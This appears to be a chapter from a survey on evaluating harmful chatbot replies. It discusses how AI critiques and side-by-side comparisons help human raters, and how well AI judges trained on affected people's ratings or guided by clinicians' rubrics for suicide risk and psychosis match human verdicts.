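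Some readers noticed things they had overlooked. One autistic participant had not considered the story ableist until reading GPT-4o's notes, and another reader said, "It defined language that always bothered me, but I couldn't explain why." The notes gave the second reader words for a harm they had already felt, but the first may have gained an insight or may have deferred to a confident critique. The researchers had picked stories in which pilot readers saw ableism and prompted GPT-4o to highlight every ableist phrase, so the study couldn't show how often such notes would persuade people to object to a harmless story.

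Some highlights failed to convince most readers. One highlighted line said that Emily, who is blind, felt a sense of accomplishment as the smell of fresh coffee filled the room. Only a third of the readers who saw it considered it ableist for treating making coffee as an achievement. Readers also disliked some corrections. One Deaf reader objected that removing a mention of deafness had weakened the portrayal of the character, and people with mental health conditions worried that gentler wording would hide how hard their lives could be. A critique that also rewrites the text can therefore introduce one harm while removing another.

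### Comparing outputs side by side

An assistant can also help a rater notice harm without offering an opinion. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website where people look for bias in AI-generated images and can compare the results of two prompts side by side. They tested it with 45 students at an American university.

One student from Pakistan looked at images for the prompt "Pakistani people" and saw nothing wrong. But the images were noticeably worse in quality than those for "Indian people". The bias was visible only as a difference between the two sets, so even an expert on prejudice might have missed it without comparing them. Students compared prompts in 74 per cent of the 164 reports they submitted, and spent over 80 per cent of their time on the comparison page. The study had no group without this page, so it doesn't show how many more problems the page helped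 people find.

The method suits harms that consist of treating people differently. A developer could ask a chatbot the same question twice, once as a blind user and once as a sighted one, and show a rater both replies. The rater might then notice that the chatbot praises only the blind user for cooking an egg. If she read a chatbot's replies to two quarreling sisters side by side, she could also see whether it sided with both, as Naveed and Fain's often did.

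A difference is not always a harm. A blind cook, for example, may need different instructions. The rater still has to judge which differences matter, and someone has to choose what to compare. The website offered examples of bias to give students ideas, and those who looked at more examples reported problems at a higher rate. But many of their reports closely resembled the examples. One student who had just seen an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles reported a problem with professional and unprofessional headshots. More than two-thirds of the labels for affected groups were race or gender, and few students looked at disability or age.

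Comparison also doesn't guarantee that other people will understand the harm a rater sees. Deng and colleagues asked 84 other people to check the reports, and on average about 80 per cent of them could see why the student considered the images harmful. For a few reports, the whole research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that few checkers belonged to the same groups as these students, which is the problem the assistance was meant to solve.

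### Learning from the AI or copying it

The same form of AI help can inform one rater but only steer another. The table lists what each form can give a rater and when it only passes on the model's opinion.

| Form of help | What the rater can gain | When it only passes on a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Score or suggested label | A reason to look again | She accepts it without looking |
| Highlighted words | Attention to a detail | She doesn't know why the words matter |
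| General explanation, such as "this perpetuates stigma" | A kind of harm to look for | She can't see how it applies |
| Specific explanation | A fact or meaning she did not know | She has no way to check it |
| Examples of usage, testimony or outcome data | Knowledge she can weigh herself | The model chose only what supports its view |
| Two outputs side by side | Attention to a difference | The model also tells her which one is worse |

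Highlights or a comparison may be enough for a rater who knows about stereotypes but was checking only for insults, while a rater who has never encountered the stereotype needs a specific explanation or testimony.

An experimenter can test whether raters are learning from AI critiques or copying them by including some mistaken critiques, such as one that calls a disabled woman's joke about her own wheelchair an insult. Counting the extra harms raters catch is not enough, because if the model is right about those harms, both learning and copying will raise sensitivity and increase the gap recovered. Raters who accept 80 per cent of the sound critiques and 75 per cent of the mistaken ones are mostly copying, but if they accept only 20 per cent of the mistaken ones, they are using some judgement of their own. The mistakes should resemble those the model makes, since raters may reject an absurd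 critique and still believe a plausible one.

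## Can an AI judge stand in for affected people or experts?

If raters mostly copy a model's critiques, a developer might as well let the model do the rating. An AI judge can read every reply a chatbot gives, which no panel of clinicians or disabled people could do. To make the judge's verdicts resemble theirs, the developer can train a model on affected people's ratings or give a general-purpose model a rubric (a scoring guide) that experts helped write. Some of the resulting judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. They are most reliable on faults that anyone could point to in the text, and much less reliable on tone and appropriateness.

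### Training on affected people's ratings

Fleisig and colleagues built an early judge of this kind in 2023, using the same collection of comments as jury learning. One model reads a comment and lists the groups it might harm. A second model predicts how offensive each rater from those groups would find the comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. It reads the comment along with a few sentences about the rater, which cover details such as age, race and politics, and answers to a short survey, including whether the rater thinks toxic posts are a problem. Averaging the predictions gives an estimate of the group's rating.

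Both steps add errors. On 100 comments the researchers labelled by hand, the system listed exactly the right groups 58 per cent of the time and got the list at least partly right 81 per cent of the time. Its predictions of a group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. Since each comment had only five raters, a group's average must often have come from only one or two people.

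The system can also imitate only the kinds of people in its data. The descriptions of raters did not mention disability, so given the compliment about a blind person's fashion sense, the system might correctly list blind people as affected but find no raters described as blind whose reactions it could predict. Raters' survey answers predicted their ratings just as well as their demographics did, and using both worked better than using either alone.

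Suvarna and colleagues trained a small Llama model directly on group members' verdicts on about 6,150 posts and tested it on another 669. The table gives the percentage of test posts on which each judge matched the members' verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perspective (existing classifier) | 58.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (existing classifier) | 63.6 |
| Llama before training | 64.3 |
| o4-mini, the best of ten existing systems | 69.7 |
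| Llama trained on outgroup ratings | 72.3 |
| Llama trained on both groups' ratings | 74.9 |
| Llama trained on ingroup ratings | 75.2 |

About 40 per cent of the posts in the collection counted as toxic, so a judge that called every post non-toxic would be right about 60 per cent of the time. OpenAI's moderation tool did only slightly better. The trained model beat o4-mini by 5.5 percentage points, or about 37 posts.

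Panels of three human outsiders matched the members' verdict on 72.5 per cent of the whole collection, so the trained model did slightly better than they did. It may be close to the highest agreement that such labels allow, because under the assumptions used earlier to estimate noise, a second panel of three members would match the first on only 76 to 83 per cent of posts.

However, most of the improvement did not depend on ratings from affected people. Training on outgroup ratings alone gave 8 of the 11 points that Llama gained. Training on ingroup ratings did better than outgroup ratings by about 19 posts, which could be chance, and better than pooled ratings by two posts. This is weak evidence that the model learned something only members of the group know.

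### An expert rubric for suicide risk

A few experts can write down what they look for, which is faster than collecting thousands of ratings. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a rubric for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. It covers whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them directly, guides the user to human help, stays supportive and respects the limits of what an AI should do. Each conversation is rated "best practice", "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm" on each point, and one serious fault is enough for the worst rating. The designers first gave the AI judge the whole rubric at once. When they turned it into a flow chart of up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, clinicians agreed more with one another and with the judge.

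*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version on 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.77. When the researchers added GPT-4o as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76. Half the pairs in that group of four contain only clinicians, so GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians must have been about 0.75, nearly as high as their agreement with one another. Four AI judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the clinicians' majority verdict.

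These figures weight all ratings equally. When most of the clinicians saw a high potential for harm, the AI judges agreed only 77 to 85 per cent of the time. A developer who relied on one of these judges would miss roughly a fifth of the most serious faults.

The test conditions were also favourable. The clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and they trained on the rubric beforehand and received feedback during the study. They found how the simulated users communicated only somewhat realistic. GPT-4o seemed to agree more closely with the clinicians when users spoke openly about suicide than when users only hinted at it, though these subgroups were small.

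### Why high recall can go with low kappa

A judge can catch nearly every harmful conversation and still be a poor judge. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether AI counsellors were harming simulated clients, for instance by blaming them or making them dependent. Two experts checked 100 of the dialogues. The judge's recall (sensitivity) was between 91.5 and 95.2 per cent, depending on whose verdicts served as the reference, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The published percentages for one of the experts imply these counts:

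| | Expert: harmful | Expert: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Judge: harmless | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 82 | 9 | 91 |

The judge caught 75 of the 82 harmful dialogues but passed only four of the nine harmless ones. It agreed with the expert on 79 dialogues, or 86.8 per cent. A judge that flagged everything would have agreed on 82. Given how often the judge and the expert each flagged a dialogue, they would agree on 80.4 per cent by chance, so

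kappa = (0.868 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.33

Kappa would still be only 0.36 if half the dialogues had been harmless and the judge had made errors at the same rates. So it is not low mainly because one verdict is much more common than the other, which can lower kappa on its own. Nine harmless dialogues are too few to measure specificity well, but the other expert called 23 dialogues harmless, and the judge agreed on only nine of those.

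False alarms matter more because of how Lee and colleagues used the judge. Their simulated client kept changing its approach until the judge flagged the counsellor as harmful or the attempts ran out, so each new attempt was another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flagged harmless dialogues five times in nine, independently each time, a counsellor that never did any harm would fail within five attempts 98 per cent of the time. The eight models in the study failed between 91 and almost 100 per cent of the time. Many of those failures were probably real, since the experts confirmed most of the flagged dialogues they saw.

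The verdicts also depended on which model was the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 41 to 62 per cent of the same replies, depending on the counsellor.

### A judge that flags almost nothing

GPT-4o-mini made the opposite mistake in a study by Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*. The researchers looked for two kinds of error in a mental health chatbot's replies: made-up facts, such as an invented drug, and omissions, such as not mentioning a crisis line to someone who is thinking of hurting herself. Every reply that GPT-4o-mini flagged for a made-up fact did contain one, but it found only 9.3 per cent of them. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was therefore

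2 × 1 × 0.093 / (1 + 0.093) ≈ 0.17

The plain average of precision and recall would be 0.55. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a judge that flags only the most obvious cases can't score well. On omissions, the same model scored about 0.6.

F1 doesn't count the harmless replies that a judge correctly passes, so it depends heavily on how common the errors are. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy implies that half the replies in this test contained a made-up fact, so a judge that flagged every reply would have an F1 of 0.67. In the full collection, only 2 per cent of replies did, and the same judge would score 0.04.

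Hussain and colleagues did better by asking a model narrower questions, such as whether a reply names something that doesn't exist, contradicts itself or sounds unprofessional. They then trained a simple classifier on labelled examples to combine the answers. This method scored 0.72 on the balanced test, modestly better than flagging everything or using a classifier based only on simple features such as a reply's length and hedging words (0.66). But the classifier that combined the model's answers was more selective, and 77 per cent of the replies it flagged did contain a made-up fact. When two models debated each reply and a third judged the debate, the score was only 0.52, which is consistent with the mixed record of weaker AI judges of debates.

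### Can a rubric turn generalists into adequate raters?

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) developed criteria with five clinicians and had people without clinical training apply them. Four chatbots replied to 16 messages based on published descriptions of patients with psychosis. In one message, the user says they can grant any wish and that they see green shadows that want to take this power away. Llama suggested creating a physical or metaphysical barrier for protection.

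Two raters answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. They agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and resolved their disagreements together. Three AI judges scored from 0.56 to 0.75 against the raters' final answers.

People without clinical training can therefore apply clinicians' criteria consistently, but we don't know whether they apply them correctly, because no clinicians rated the replies. Both raters might have overlooked the same subtle validation, as Chi and colleagues' generalists overlooked endorsement. (The AI judges in that study had a fuller guide and came closer to the experts.) To check the raters' answers, Reese and colleagues could have several clinicians answer the same 448 questions. Other clinicians could say which replies they consider unsafe without seeing the criteria, which would show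 whether the criteria leave anything out.

Hussain and colleagues found that members of the public detected errors better than therapists did, with an average F1 of 0.67 compared with 0.43. This is weak evidence in favour of generalists, because the researchers had first removed 178 of their 233 raters for low scores, including some who had never come across an error, and only nine therapists remained.

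A rubric seems to help most with faults that are plain in the text. In the psychosis study, a majority vote of the three AI judges matched the raters almost perfectly on whether a reply suggested professional help (0.97), but poorly on whether it embellished the delusion (0.34). In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), a test of models as therapists, three AI judges agreed closely with one another on whether replies contained an acknowledgement (kappa 0.87), but much less on whether replies were appropriate (0.27).

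*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI judges with three psychiatrically trained raters. The AI judges ranked nine chatbots much as the experts did on guidance, but not on safety, and they overrated empathy by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The safety rankings differed partly because the experts' average scores for the chatbots all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little to rank. Even a perfect ranking of chatbots would not show that a judge can spot a particular dangerous reply.

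Clinicians can find the same questions hard. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests chatbots that talk to adolescents about mental health. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement (alpha) was only 0.55, largely because they disagreed about whether a criterion applied. A generalist who follows such a rubric has to decide whether each criterion applies, even though clinicians disagree about it.

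A rater who applies a rubric perfectly also repeats its mistakes. The psychosis criteria count it as a fault when a chatbot questions a user's delusion, because the user may then look for more evidence to defend it. Yet Reese and colleagues cite clinical guidelines that recommend encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. Both may be right, since a therapist knows her patient and a chatbot does not. But the raters and AI judges had to apply the criteria as written.

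The rubrics for emotional support conflict more directly. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a client complains that coworkers are deliberately leaving her out of meetings, and the counsellor gently asks whether there could be another explanation. Their rubric counts this as mild gaslighting, or making someone doubt her own experience. Chi and colleagues would probably call it reframing, and they worry that a chatbot fails to do this when it takes a user's side against her sister. Two AI judges could each apply one of these rubrics correctly and give opposite verdicts on the same reply.

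### Harms the judge has not met

A judge that matched people's judgments on past cases may fail when a new slur or a new kind of harm appears. Suvarna and colleagues partly tested this by trying their trained model on posts about groups absent from its training data. Its F1 was 0.74, compared with 0.70 for Llama before training, and it also improved by two to four points on two other collections, so some of what it learned carried over. These results don't show that the model could interpret a newly coined insult, because posts about an unfamiliar group can repeat old stereotypes, and past ratings may not reveal what a new insult means.

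The share of errors an AI judge catches can depend on the dataset. GPT-4o-mini found 9.3 per cent of the made-up facts in Hussain and colleagues' own data and 1.6 per cent of those in a public dataset of mental health conversations.

A developer can update the judge to catch new harms. Experts can add a sentence to a rubric in an afternoon, although retraining a model requires new ratings. But someone has to notice the new harm first. Checking a random sample of the replies that the judge passed works only if the harm is fairly common. If it occurs in one reply in 1,000, a sample of 300 has about a 26 per cent chance of containing an example. Reports from affected users would probably reveal it sooner.

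The sample also must not depend too much on the judge. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical AI, physicians reviewed replies that an AI judge had already labelled. The researchers had built the first two sets of replies around the judge's labels. These sets contained too few unsafe replies to estimate the judge's sensitivity, so the researchers had to add a third set with more.

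### Dissent and shared blind spots

An AI judge that agrees with the average rater can hide disagreement among raters. The three clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study were unanimous on three-quarters of the points they rated and split two to one on nearly all the rest. Even a judge that always matched the majority would contradict one of them about a quarter of the time. Some of these disagreements were serious, and the most common was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

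Developers could instead have the judge predict how much a group's members will disagree with each other. Fleisig and colleagues' system predicts the variance of the members' ratings with an average error of 1.22, compared with 1.69 for a model that ignores who is rating. An error of 1.22 is still large, roughly the difference in variance between two members who give the same rating and two whose ratings are two points apart. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the predictions to choose which comments to send to members of the group, and warn against using them as a substitute for asking those members.

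Several AI judges may be little better than one if they make the same mistakes. On factual questions, the nine judges shared so many errors that they were worth about two independent votes. The three-judge panel in the psychosis study scored 0.74, slightly below its best member. In Bentley and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other (0.87) more than either did with the clinicians' majority (0.81 and 0.82). Shared blind spots could explain this, but the confidence intervals overlap, and two models may also interpret a rubric more consistently than clinicians do.

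On other questions, such as whether a therapy reply is appropriate, AI judges disagree so often that they can't all be making the same mistakes. A developer can use that disagreement to decide which replies people should read. A majority vote may discard that information. When Hussain and colleagues used a majority vote of three companies' models to detect made-up facts, F1 was only 0.37. A classifier trained on the same models' detailed scores, including how far they disagreed, reached 0.73. But training it required human labels, and disagreement can't flag the remark about fashion sense if every model classifies it as merely a compliment. Affected people would therefore have to read some of the remarks that all the models classify as harmless.
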